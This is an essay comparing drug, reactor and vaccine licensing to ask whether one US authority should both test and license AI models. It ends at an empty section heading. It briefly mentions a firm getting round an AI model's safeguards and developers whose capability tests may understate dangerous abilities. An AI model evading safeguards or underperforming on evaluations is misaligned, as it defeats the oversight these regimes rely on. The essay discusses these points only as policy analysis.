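# Should one government authority both test and license AI models? Precedents from medicines, aviation and nuclear safety

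## Testing, licensing and the case for and against combining them

To guard against dangerous AI models, a government body can test them, decide whether developers may release them, or do both. Evaluation here means testing a product, often an AI model, to find out what it can do and what harm it could cause. A licence is the official permission a firm needs to sell, fly, operate or release a product. Depending on the industry, officials also call it an approval, an authorisation or a certification. Medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors have needed licences for decades. All three licences depend on tests, but who runs the tests varies considerably.

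Rules that tie a licence to prior tests are called approval regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines.) *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes much the same thing and gives three American examples. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of an aircraft and then, separately, its production. The FDA follows a drug through successive stages of research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it.

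Approval regulation goes further than a duty to test because it also lets an official refuse approval. A 2023 US executive order, which Carpenter and Ezell mention, required AI developers to report certain test results to the government, but no official had to approve anything based on them. Under both definitions, though, the firm can run the tests itself, so approval regulation leaves open whether the authority that grants approval should also do the testing.

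That gap matters in December 2026 because the United States has a voluntary testing scheme, an improvised power to stop releases, and several proposals for stronger controls. President Trump's order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, but expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI developer Anthropic suspend its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). By September Senate negotiators were drafting a power to block unsafe models, and the dispute was over who would run the tests (Stan, *Senate AI bill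 would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A House bill of 10 November would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models and would generally allow deployment only if developers followed its recommendations (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Democrats won majorities in both houses that month, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) interprets the result as close to a mandate to act on AI.

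### Seven tasks

People who argue about whether one authority should "regulate" a product often have different jobs in mind. It helps to distinguish seven of them.

| Task | What it involves | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting standards | Deciding what a product must achieve and how to measure it | The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for cars |
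| Running tests | Carrying out the evaluation oneself | NHTSA puts dummies in cars and drives the cars into walls |
| Checking others' tests | Going through results that someone else produced | The FDA reviews trials that a drug company ran |
| Granting licences | Saying yes or no to sale, flight, operation or release | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows a company to start up a reactor |
| Monitoring after release | Watching for harm once the product is in use | The FDA collects reports of side effects from drugs already on sale |
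| Investigating accidents | Working out why something went wrong | The US National Transportation Safety Board studies the wreck of an airliner |
| Promoting the industry | Helping it grow | The US Atomic Energy Commission, until its abolition in the 1970s, encouraged civilian nuclear power |

Most authorities do several regulatory jobs. The FDA and its European counterpart require tests and decide which drugs can be sold. Carpenter and Ezell note that both agencies also inspect factories, order further trials after approval, collect reports of side effects, revise labels and police advertising. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, writes standards and crash-tests cars, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no federal official licenses a new model before it goes on sale.

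The dispute over AI is about whether one authority should both run tests and grant licences. Checking tests run by others is closely related to both tasks and causes much of the confusion, because an authority can be very good at judging trials that it never ran.

### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a stake or duty that gives an official or authority a reason to favour one result over the accurate one. An official with a conflict may still report accurately, so a conflict is a reason to look for bias, but proof of bias has to come from the decisions themselves. A conflict of interest is a much less serious charge than regulatory capture, in which an industry deliberately and consistently turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

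Four sources of conflict come up again and again in the history of licensing:

- A duty to promote. If the law tells an authority to help an industry grow (a promotional mandate), every refusal sets back part of the authority's own job.
- Its own earlier work. An authority that designed the test, or cleared the previous version of the product, may have to find fault with itself in order to refuse. This is self-review.
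- Reliance on the firm's staff. An authority can transfer tests or findings to outside people (delegation), and some of those people may draw their salaries from the applicant, the firm that wants the licence.
- Payment by the firm. Regulated firms may fund the authority through user fees. A proposal for AI companies by Representative Pramila Jayapal, which Broadband Breakfast describes in *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would create an authority that charters smaller firms, manages federal testing and lives on charter fees.

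Of these problems, only self-review can come from combining testing and licensing. A promotional mandate or dependence on fees can distort the judgement of even an authority that has never run a test. Reliance on the firm's engineers tends to grow when an authority does too little testing of its own. So when a licensing authority has gone wrong, it takes some care to work out which arrangement was at fault.

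### The argument against combining

The case for keeping the two jobs in different hands rests on four premises:

1. Whoever designs a test becomes committed to it.
2. The power to license brings pressure over the result.
3. Pressure bends tests.
4. Separation removes the pressure without losing knowledge that the decision needs.

An authority's commitment to its past decisions can bias its judgment even without outside pressure. If the people who chose what a test measures and set its pass mark later learn that it misses something, they have to admit that they cleared earlier products on weak grounds. This problem could arise with AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that earlier methods looked only at the final result, such as whether the agent had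 booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake made along the way. An authority that had already licensed agents using such tests would have a motive to doubt him.

One objection is that a test's designers usually know its weak spots better than anyone, and scientists do revise their own methods. The premise also applies more to designing tests than to running them. An authority that writes the test protocol but leaves others to run the test is just as committed to that protocol, so moving the laboratory elsewhere would not solve the problem.

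Companies have little reason to lobby over a result unless something depends on it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company earns more from its newest products than from its older ones, so its profits depend on continuing to win approvals. They rightly conclude that this gives the company strong reasons to behave well in front of the regulator, but it also gives the company reasons to pressure the regulator.

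Pressure on an authority can also come from parties other than applicants. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory vetting, traces the June suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 to another company, which had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted administration officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton worries that giving the executive branch power over releases invites more interference of this kind, including for reasons unrelated to safety. The episode is decent evidence that the power to stop a release attracts pressure, but poor evidence that pressure distorts tests, because by Sexton's account the order did not rest on a systematic evaluation.

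Officials under pressure can distort a test more easily when it leaves them more discretion. Without falsifying anything, they can choose an easier test, omit a harm, interpret a doubtful result generously or withhold the findings. Drug trials leave fairly little discretion over familiar harms. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which regulators know to look for and can estimate with established statistics. They think the harms from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) are much harder to pin down in this way. If they are right, AI evaluations depend more on judgement, which is easier to influence than mortality figures.

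Separating testing from licensing may not remove the pressure on testers. If the licensor must follow the tester's verdict, anyone who wants the licence will put pressure on the tester. If the licensor may set the verdict aside, the pressure stays with the licensor, and the tests may be unbiased but have little effect on the decision. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), has no power to license models, yet the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to industry. They have no altered finding to point to so far, but the case counts against the idea that testers face pressure only when they also license.

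The other claim is that separating the jobs does not deprive the licensing decision of knowledge it needs. Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft bill that separates them, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators would assess the models, the Commerce Department would weigh their reports, and only a federal judge could order a suspension. The AI companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the outcome. Sexton had already raised two doubts about a related scheme for independent verification organisations, private bodies with official credentials that would audit AI developers. Auditors paid by the companies may approve them without proper scrutiny, and private firms will find it harder than a government agency to get classified information about threats. On that view, separation replaces one conflict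 of interest with another and loses some knowledge.

### The argument for combining

Supporters of combining testing and licensing first point out that a tester with no power over developers is weak. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models but cannot block them, would not get access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Private evaluation firms are in the same position, since the companies can limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press noted. Sexton says developers can leave the voluntary American scheme at any time.

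Carpenter and Ezell explain why a veto changes this. A regulator can insist on particular test practices because the firm needs the results to get approval. A firm will also run more tests if it expects the regulator to judge more strictly than it would itself. Testing and the veto, they write, "reinforce each other". This is the best theoretical support for combining testing and licensing. In their account, however, the firm runs the tests, while the regulator orders them, watches and reads the results. That supports giving one authority both the power to demand tests and the power to refuse a licence, but the case for a government laboratory needs a further argument.

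A legislature could also solve the access problem without a veto, by giving the tester a legal right to the model, backed by fines, but no say over its release. Some testers do not need such a right. NHTSA can buy cars from dealers, so carmakers cannot refuse it access. A tester cannot get an AI model this way before its release.

Even with a right of access, a tester may find something alarming and the product may go on sale anyway. Sexton makes a related complaint that two House proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, provide for a good deal of oversight but never require anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. Giving the tester that decision would solve the problem, and so might requiring whoever decides to answer the tester's findings in writing.

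A licensing authority without its own testers may not notice what is missing from a company's submission. Carpenter and Ezell describe the file that a drug company submits as massive, and say the company sees its trials more precisely than the regulator does and sometimes holds records that the regulator never sees. An AI developer may report that its model could not do something dangerous when its testers did not try very hard to make it do so. An official who has spent months trying to draw dangerous abilities out of models is more likely to spot this than one who has only read about it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the November House bill, says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

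None of this quite proves that the licensing authority must run the tests itself. It could hire former testers, or commission a few tests of its own to check the applicant's claims. How much hands-on work an authority needs to stay competent is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between drugs and language models.

Speed is a more practical reason for combining them. Sexton observes that developers release new models every few months, while the FDA and similar agencies can take years. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, after which the developer may deploy even if the government has not finished. With so little time, a body that has to write up its findings for a second body loses days it might not have. Both bodies would also need staff from the same small pool of people who know how to test these systems.

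Both arguments depend on claims about how officials and firms behave when money and safety are at stake, and older licensing systems provide a long record of that behaviour. The later sections compare these claims with that record, beginning with medicines and reactors, where the applicant does most of the testing and the state decides whether to grant a licence.

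## Applicants test and the state decides: medicines and reactors

This is the commonest kind of approval regulation, and the United States adopted it for medicines in two steps, each after a disaster.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a syrup of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and nobody at the company had tested the mixture for toxicity, because no law required it. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA had grounds to seize the syrup only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required firms to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But if officials raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days, the firm could start selling.

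In 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. She also pressed the company about a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had connected thalidomide with severe limb malformations in babies whose mothers had taken it. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. Since then a firm has had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, and has had to prove through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that the drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe.

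Neither statute gave the FDA the job of running trials, and Kelsey ran no experiments. She had the company's file, a journal and the power to keep saying no. Her case is decent evidence that a licensing authority can protect the public without a laboratory. But she was stubborn, and under the 1938 act a less persistent reviewer could have let the 60 days run out.

### One drug through the FDA

Suppose a firm today has a pill that it hopes will prevent second heart attacks. After laboratory and animal tests, it files an investigational new drug application, which contains the results and a plan for the first trial in people. The FDA has 30 days to review it, according to *Drug Development Overview* by Biotility, a training centre at the University of Florida. If officials do nothing in that time, the trial can begin. If they find the risk unreasonable, they can impose a clinical hold. The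 FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* says that a hold can delay a trial or stop one already under way, and that it lasts until the firm has dealt with the problem.

The firm designs and runs the trials, or hires others to do so. Phase 1 usually gives the pill to a few dozen healthy volunteers to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 gives it to a few hundred patients for a first indication of whether it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The organisers assign patients to the groups at random and try to keep both patients and doctors "blind" to who is taking what.

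Before phase 3 the firm usually discusses the design with FDA staff, and it can ask them to agree in writing that a trial of a certain size, with a certain comparison and main outcome, could support approval. The firm also writes down how it will analyse the results before anyone sees them. Agreeing these things in advance makes it harder for the firm to change its criteria for success later, and gives it some assurance that the FDA won't change them either. But in February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for a flu vaccine, on the grounds that the trial had compared it with something other than the best available care. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said that FDA staff had discussed and agreed the study before it began, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. A week later the agency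 agreed to review the application, provided Moderna ran another study in older adults after approval. If Bancel's account is right, the FDA found fault with a design its own staff had agreed to, whereas the worry about self-review is that an agency will be reluctant to do so.

Firms traditionally needed two successful phase 3 trials, which reduced the risk of approving a useless drug. Under the conventional statistical threshold, such a drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial and about a 0.06% chance of appearing to work in two independent trials, according to Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard*. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders made one trial the default, backed by other evidence such as data on how the drug acts in the body. They argued that a badly designed trial still misleads when a firm repeats it. Steven Grossman, a regulatory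 consultant, told BioSpace, in *It’s Official* (2026), that he had worked on drugs that did very well in a first study and worse in a second.

The change is smaller than it sounds, because one trial already supported 66% of the new drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2024, according to an AgencyIQ count reported in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. But the six-in-10,000 figure assumes that neither trial is biased. With only one trial, there is no second result to expose a bias, so the FDA's reviewers have more to catch.

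FDA reviewers rely mainly on the firm's raw data. A new drug application must include reports on all the firm's studies, with the data and analyses, as the FDA's *Step 4* explains. For the main trials, the FDA expects electronic records for each patient as well as the firm's summary. An FDA statistician can then rerun the firm's analysis and try others, for example by putting back patients whom the firm excluded or by counting everyone who dropped out as a treatment failure. If the benefit disappears under a reasonable alternative analysis, the result depended on the firm's choices.

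Meanwhile inspectors visit trial sites and compare the firm's records with the hospital's, looking for signs that someone has invented, altered or withheld data. The FDA may also put difficult questions to an advisory committee of outside experts, which meets in public and whose advice the FDA can reject. The review team then makes a recommendation and a senior official decides. If the official decides against approval, the agency sends the firm a letter listing the application's faults.

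### How an audit stopped Anturane

The case of Anturane, a drug tested for preventing deaths after a heart attack, shows what this checking can do. Ciba-Geigy already sold Anturane to lower uric acid when, in 1975, it began a trial in more than 1,500 patients who had recently had a heart attack. Robert Temple, the FDA official who later audited the deaths, described the episode in a talk, *Data Quality* (2018). Early results seemed spectacular, with a 48.5% reduction in cardiac deaths, nearly all of it from fewer sudden deaths. In November 1979 the FDA's advisory committee recommended approving the drug to prevent sudden death in the first six months after a heart attack. In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the final report with a supportive editorial.

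The FDA had doubts by then. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, had told it that one patient's cause of death had changed between reports. Ciba-Geigy's first submission also contained typed copies of the patient records instead of the handwritten originals, and left out the forms on which doctors had described each death. John Harter, an FDA reviewer, demanded the originals and the forms.

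Using these, Temple checked about half of the deaths and found that they had been classified inconsistently, usually in the drug's favour. One patient on Anturane died 26 days after a second heart attack, and his death was attributed to that heart attack. A patient on placebo died 20 days after a second heart attack, and this was classified as a sudden death. Ciba-Geigy had reported 24 early sudden deaths on placebo and six on Anturane. Temple's corrections had changed these counts to 18 and 11 by the time he concluded that the classification was unreliable and stopped checking.

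He also found that the trial had dropped nine patients as ineligible after they died, eight of whom had been on Anturane. The table shows how the death counts change when those patients are included. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large between the groups if the drug did nothing, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05.

| Deaths counted | Placebo | Anturane | p-value |
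| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As Ciba-Geigy presented them | 62 | 43 | 0.058 |
| With the nine patients restored | 63 | 51 | Above 0.2 |
| With all other excluded deaths restored too | 82 | 65 | 0.162 |

The FDA refused the application in April 1980, against its committee's advice.

Temple's reclassification of deaths is the weaker part of the evidence. He did it alone and knew which patients had taken the drug, so his judgement could have been biased against it, a weakness he acknowledges. The exclusions are much harder to dispute, because anyone can check the count of nine patients. The case does not prove that Ciba-Geigy cheated, because nobody established how the bias got in. Temple says that an analyst central to the trial died in a car accident while the FDA was uncovering the problems.

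The FDA caught this without running a trial, which matters for the question of who should test. It needed the original records, the right to insist on them, and officials willing to overrule a committee and a leading journal. It also needed a tip from outside, much as Kelsey had found her warning about nerve damage in a journal rather than in Merrell's file. We can't tell from one success like this how many biased trials got past reviewers who had no such tip.

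### Europe splits the decision

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also relies on the firm's trials, but several bodies share the judging. For most new medicines, a committee with a member from each EU country picks two of its members to lead the assessment. Assessors at their national authorities study the application and write reports, and the other countries comment. The committee then recommends approval or refusal, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the legal decision for all member countries.

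This arrangement separates the people who know the evidence from the institution that signs the licence, but it may do little to shield those people from pressure. The Commission has no drug reviewers of its own and almost always follows the committee, so a firm has to persuade the committee. European assessors have also traditionally worked from the firm's analyses and asked for more where they had doubts. The EMA did not begin a pilot scheme for receiving patient-level data until 2022. Under the older practice, an assessor would have had to suspect the Anturane exclusions before looking for them.

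### One reactor through the NRC

Most of the safety evidence for a reactor comes from calculation, because nobody can build hundreds of reactors to measure how often they melt down. Engineers use computer programs to predict what would happen if, for example, a cooling pipe broke, and check the programs against experiments on components and scaled-down cooling circuits. The finished plant also goes through start-up tests.

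TerraPower, which recently received a permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build Kemmerer Unit 1 in Wyoming, is taking the older of two licensing routes. It first submitted a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the site and the design and estimates the consequences of the accidents that the plant must withstand. This was enough for a construction permit. To run the plant, TerraPower will need a separate operating licence, which requires a final version of the report covering the completed design.

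The alternative is a combined licence, which settles both questions before construction. The applicant must submit a much more complete design at the start, and the NRC attaches a list of inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass before anyone loads fuel. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) mentions that opponents get another, limited chance of a hearing before the reactor starts. Each route has a drawback for an official trying to judge impartially. With two licences, officials know most about the plant at the second stage, when a refusal would leave a finished building worth billions of dollars unused. With a combined licence, less money is at stake when they decide, but they must judge the plant before it is built.

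NRC staff then review the safety analysis report and send the applicant written questions, often hundreds, which the applicant has to answer. They also do their own calculations, using programs the NRC maintains. One of these, TRACE, simulates how coolant behaves when something breaks. Staff can model the applicant's plant, run the same accident and see whether they get a similar result. If they don't, the applicant has to explain the difference or change something.

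This is the closest reactor licensing comes to having one authority both test and license. The staff choose which accidents to recalculate, and much of what they feed into the program comes from the applicant, so their recalculations can check the applicant's tests but cannot replace them. Staff may be inclined to trust a program their own agency wrote, but the applicant has its own program, and any disagreement between the two gives both sides something to investigate. The FDA's reanalysis is less independent, because its statisticians analyze data from the same patients as the firm's statisticians.

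An independent panel of engineers and scientists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviews important applications. Until this year, a public hearing followed. Congress made hearings compulsory in 1957 because the NRC's predecessor both regulated and encouraged nuclear power, a conflict discussed in a later section. The NRC came to use the hearing to check whether its staff had reviewed the application properly. Kemmerer had such a hearing, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026).

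In June the Commission turned the compulsory hearing into a public meeting, held about 30 days after the NRC accepts a complete application and before the staff have reviewed it. Members of the public can speak for up to five minutes each. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) defends the change on the grounds that the staff have decades of experience, the advisory committee still sees significant new designs, and the old hearing gave the public no chance to speak. It concludes that another formal check on the staff is "simply unnecessary". The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert objects, in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), that the new meeting produces no findings and binds nobody.

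Both sides have a point. People who live near a site get a chance to raise problems while the staff can still act on them. But a hearing held before the staff's review is written can't check that review, and the Commission has given up a formal occasion to question its own staff. How much this matters depends on how often the old hearings changed anything, and neither side gives figures.

Opponents can still contest specific parts of an application. Under rules for cases announced from 3 December, hearings begin as soon as possible after a judge accepts an objection, rather than after the staff finish their technical review (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The NRC also no longer has to hand over a file of staff documents at the start. Objectors will therefore have less of the staff's work to go on. The basic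 test for accepting an objection has not changed.

Another rule from 2026 lets applicants reuse tests and analyses from demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has authorised. The NRC says it will still do its own review and has delegated nothing. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, worry about secret data and about military projects that accept different risks, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The quality of the NRC's review will depend on who is left to do it. In May Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress that the agency was losing its most senior and experienced people and replacing them with interns and fellows. Inexperienced reviewers may not know which calculations in a safety analysis report to redo.

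### What the firm still controls

In both industries the firm decides what to test. A drug company can compare its pill with a weak rival, or recruit patients who are younger and healthier than those who will take it. A reactor designer chooses the experiments that support its programs. Regulators respond with rules and early meetings. The FDA can warn that it won't accept a comparison, and the NRC sets out the kinds of accident that an application must cover. These measures work best for products that resemble earlier ones. Kemmerer uses liquid sodium as its coolant where ordinary American power reactors use water, so NRC staff have less experience to help them spot what the designer has left out.

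The firm also decides when to stop testing. The Anturane organisers looked at their results and announced them before the trial had run its planned course. This can make a drug seem better than it is, because early results vary widely and organisers may be tempted to publish when chance has favoured the drug. A company can also abandon a trial that is going badly and not report it. Reactor designers similarly choose when to stop checking their calculations. Under NRC rules, the metal tubes around the fuel in an ordinary water-cooled reactor must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) if the coolant escapes. Once a calculation comes in under that limit, the designer has little reason to look for an assumption that would push it over.

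For drugs, the main safeguard against this is public registration. Since 2007, American law has required firms to register most trials beyond phase 1 around the time they begin, including the main outcome, and generally to post the results within a year of finishing. If the Anturane trial had been registered with cardiovascular deaths as its main outcome, anyone could have seen that sudden deaths in the first six months were a different outcome. Registration only helps if firms comply, though. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that, on average, results appeared after the one-year limit.

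The firm has less freedom over what to submit than over its other choices, at least on paper. Drug companies must send in all their studies, and reactor applicants must give the NRC complete and accurate information. Inspectors can compare a submission with the records behind it, and anyone who knowingly lies to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. The threat of prison deters people from inventing patients or hiding a failed experiment, but not from running a trial with a weak comparison or stopping a calculation at a convenient point, because a firm can report both truthfully.

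## The state both tests and licenses: vaccines

Vaccine makers also test their own products, but the US licensing authority has had its own laboratory for more than a century and can test the same batches. This is the closest of the older systems to a single government body that would both test AI models and decide whether they can be released.

The arrangement goes back to two outbreaks of tetanus in 1901. In St Louis, 13 children died after treatment with diphtheria antitoxin, a serum made from horses' blood. One of the horses had caught tetanus, and nobody had tested its serum before doctors used it. In Camden, New Jersey, nine children died after smallpox vaccinations. Congress passed the Biologics Control Act in 1902, which required firms to hold a federal licence to sell vaccines and serums across state lines. The federal laboratory that became NIH ran the system from 1903 until 1972,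 according to the National Library of Medicine. CBER, the FDA centre that now runs it, noted around 2002 that the act had survived more or less intact.

A vaccine manufacturer needs a licence for the product and the factory, and may then need official clearance for each batch, or "lot", before sale. This clearance is called batch release. It exists because vaccines are made from living organisms, which vary, so one good batch doesn't guarantee that the next will be good. The firm submits a protocol, a detailed record of how it made and tested the batch, often with samples. Officials read the protocol and choose whether to test the samples themselves.

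### The Cutter incident

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus that the manufacturer had killed with formaldehyde. If any virus survived, the vaccine could cause the disease. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity, organised a large field trial for 1954, and William Workman, who ran NIH's Laboratory of Biologics Control, helped it to prepare the provisional manufacturing standards. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) contains a calendar of what followed. (NIH was part of the Service.)

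The manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government each tested every lot meant for the trial. Two of the first six lots failed the government's tests and another two failed the manufacturer's, so the charity's advisers delayed the trial by four weeks. The next ten lots passed, and the trial went ahead with vaccine from Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in Berkeley, California, had also made lots that passed, but the charity wanted few suppliers to keep the vaccine uniform.

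Bernice Eddy, a scientist in Workman's laboratory, was testing Cutter vaccine in August 1954 when three of six samples paralysed monkeys. She told Workman, who never told the committee that advised on licensing, according to Infinite Women's *Bernice Eddy*, a short online biography and a weak source for such a serious charge. Eddy did discuss the "Cutter scandal" and the holding back of her polio vaccine research in a 1986 interview, catalogued by the National Library of Medicine as *Eddy, Bernice, Dec. 4, 1986*. But the Service's calendar omits her finding and dates firms' first submissions of commercial lots to January 1955. If both dates are right, she had tested earlier material, and her finding was a warning about Cutter's process rather than about the batches that later harmed children.

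On 12 April 1955 researchers at the University of Michigan announced that the vaccine worked, and the government licensed it within hours, as *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’* recounts. That day the laboratory issued its first official requirements for the vaccine, a panel of consultants unanimously recommended licensing, and the health secretary licensed six firms. The laboratory had been reading protocols since January, so by the next day it had released 13 lots, four of them Cutter's. By 27 April it had released 40, most of them on the basis of the manufacturers' records. It had finished its own monkey tests on only six of the released lots. On about half it had also finished the more sensitive tissue culture test, in which technicians put vaccine on living cells and watch for signs of virus.

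The first report of polio in a child who had received Cutter vaccine came from Chicago on 25 April, and five more came from California the next day. On 27 April the Surgeon General, who headed the Service, asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the firm alerted its distributors within an hour. On 7 May he recommended suspending all polio vaccination until scientists had inspected every manufacturer.

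The evidence against Cutter's vaccine was strong. By late May the Service had counted 17 polio cases per 100,000 people who received it, compared with fewer than one per 100,000 for the other makers combined. In 43 of 55 Cutter cases with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb, much as it did in monkeys injected with live virus. E. John Bell of the Rocky Mountain Laboratory also isolated poliovirus from a lot of Cutter vaccine, as the CDC (1955) reported that summer.

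Counts of the victims differ. In August the Service reported 79 cases among about 401,000 vaccinated children and 90 among their contacts, according to Time's *Cutter Verdict*. By October Nathanson and Hall (1955), in *A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis*, had counted 204 cases, the same 79 plus 105 family members and 20 people in the wider community. They classed 158 of these as paralytic and recorded 11 deaths. Publishers Weekly's *The Cutter Incident*, a review of a book by the vaccine researcher Paul Offit, gives 40,000 ill children, 200 permanently paralysed and 10 dead. *Vaccine Hesitancy* also gives 10 deaths, with 200 people permanently disabled, but puts the number of mild cases at 70,000.

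The totals differ mostly because people counted different things. In 1955, epidemiologists counted illnesses reported as polio. Most polio infections cause no symptoms or only a mild illness, so the larger totals must be estimates. The difference between 158 paralytic cases and 200 people permanently paralysed is harder to explain, though Nathanson and Hall expected to add a few cases.

In late May the Service announced new rules that required manufacturers to run more tests at two critical points, including a tissue culture test on vaccine in its final containers, and to sample every batch the same way. The requirements had been only guidance until then, but were to become binding regulations. NIH turned the laboratory into a larger Division of Biologics Standards, and in July the Division posted a scientist to each of the six manufacturers.

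### Why the virus got through

The process was rushed. The charity had ordered vaccine in 1954 to keep firms producing after the trial, and the laboratory wanted supplies ready for the summer of 1955, when polio would spread. The Service's calendar does not mention politicians pressing Workman, although the whole country was waiting for the vaccine. With a few more weeks the laboratory could have finished its own tests, but they might not have found the virus.

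Besides Eddy's warnings, the laboratory knew that four of the first six trial lots had failed a test somewhere. But it did not know how often firms went on failing, because their protocols covered only the lots they wanted released, not those they had thrown away. When officials asked for the full record in May 1955, they learned that manufacturers had quite often found live virus after the killing process should have finished. Workman's laboratory had not asked about the discarded lots, even though it had experienced testers, who are supposed to help an authority notice such gaps.

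The tests were also weak, partly because a small sample can easily miss rare live virus. Suppose a batch contains one live virus particle per 1,000 doses, scattered at random, and a laboratory tests 60 doses with a method that never misses a particle. The sample will contain 60/1,000 = 0.06 particles on average. The chance that it contains none is e^(−0.06), or about 94%, so the test finds the virus only about 6% of the time. Yet a batch of 100,000 doses would contain about 100 live particles. Ten such batches in a row would all pass about 55% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching one such batch, the laboratory would have to test about 3,000 doses.

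Repeating the test on another 60 doses in a second laboratory raises the chance of detection from 6% to 11%, whether or not that laboratory belongs to the licensing authority. The Service similarly concluded in 1955 that simply repeating industry's tests "adds little to the safety factor", and that its scientists should concentrate on watching production and improving the tests.

Some Cutter batches were probably much worse than the one in this example. *Polio Vaccine* (2026), from the American Association of Immunologists (AAI), estimates that 120,000 doses contained live virus, roughly three in ten of all the Cutter doses that people received. A sample of 60 from a batch with that proportion would almost certainly have contained live virus. If the estimate is right, either testers failed to detect live virus in their samples, or it was in vaccine that nobody sampled. AAI blames cell debris,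 which shielded the virus from the formaldehyde. The Service admitted that it did not know how long technicians had to watch a tissue culture before they could declare it free of live virus.

According to Treanor (2006), Offit's *The Cutter Incident* also blames a combination of causes, including a process for killing the virus that the manufacturers did not fully understand. A jury later found that Cutter had not been negligent but held the firm liable for breaching an implied warranty that the vaccine was safe.

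Combining testing and licensing explains only part of this. Workman had helped write the standards, his laboratory tested the vaccine, and he recommended the licences, so if he did suppress Eddy's result, nobody outside his laboratory could have insisted on seeing it. A separate testing body might have had to send her findings to the licensing authority in writing. But it would have used the same monkeys and tissue cultures, and would have known no more about the discarded lots unless it had asked.

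The Public Health Service also ran the voluntary scheme that shared out the vaccine among the states, and it monitored safety, as *The Surveillance of poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* sets out. These roles gave it a reason to play down the outbreak, but it asked for a recall within two days of the first report and by August had publicly found fault with its own safety tests. However, a vaccine that merely fails to work is much easier to miss than one that paralyses children.

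### Weak flu vaccines

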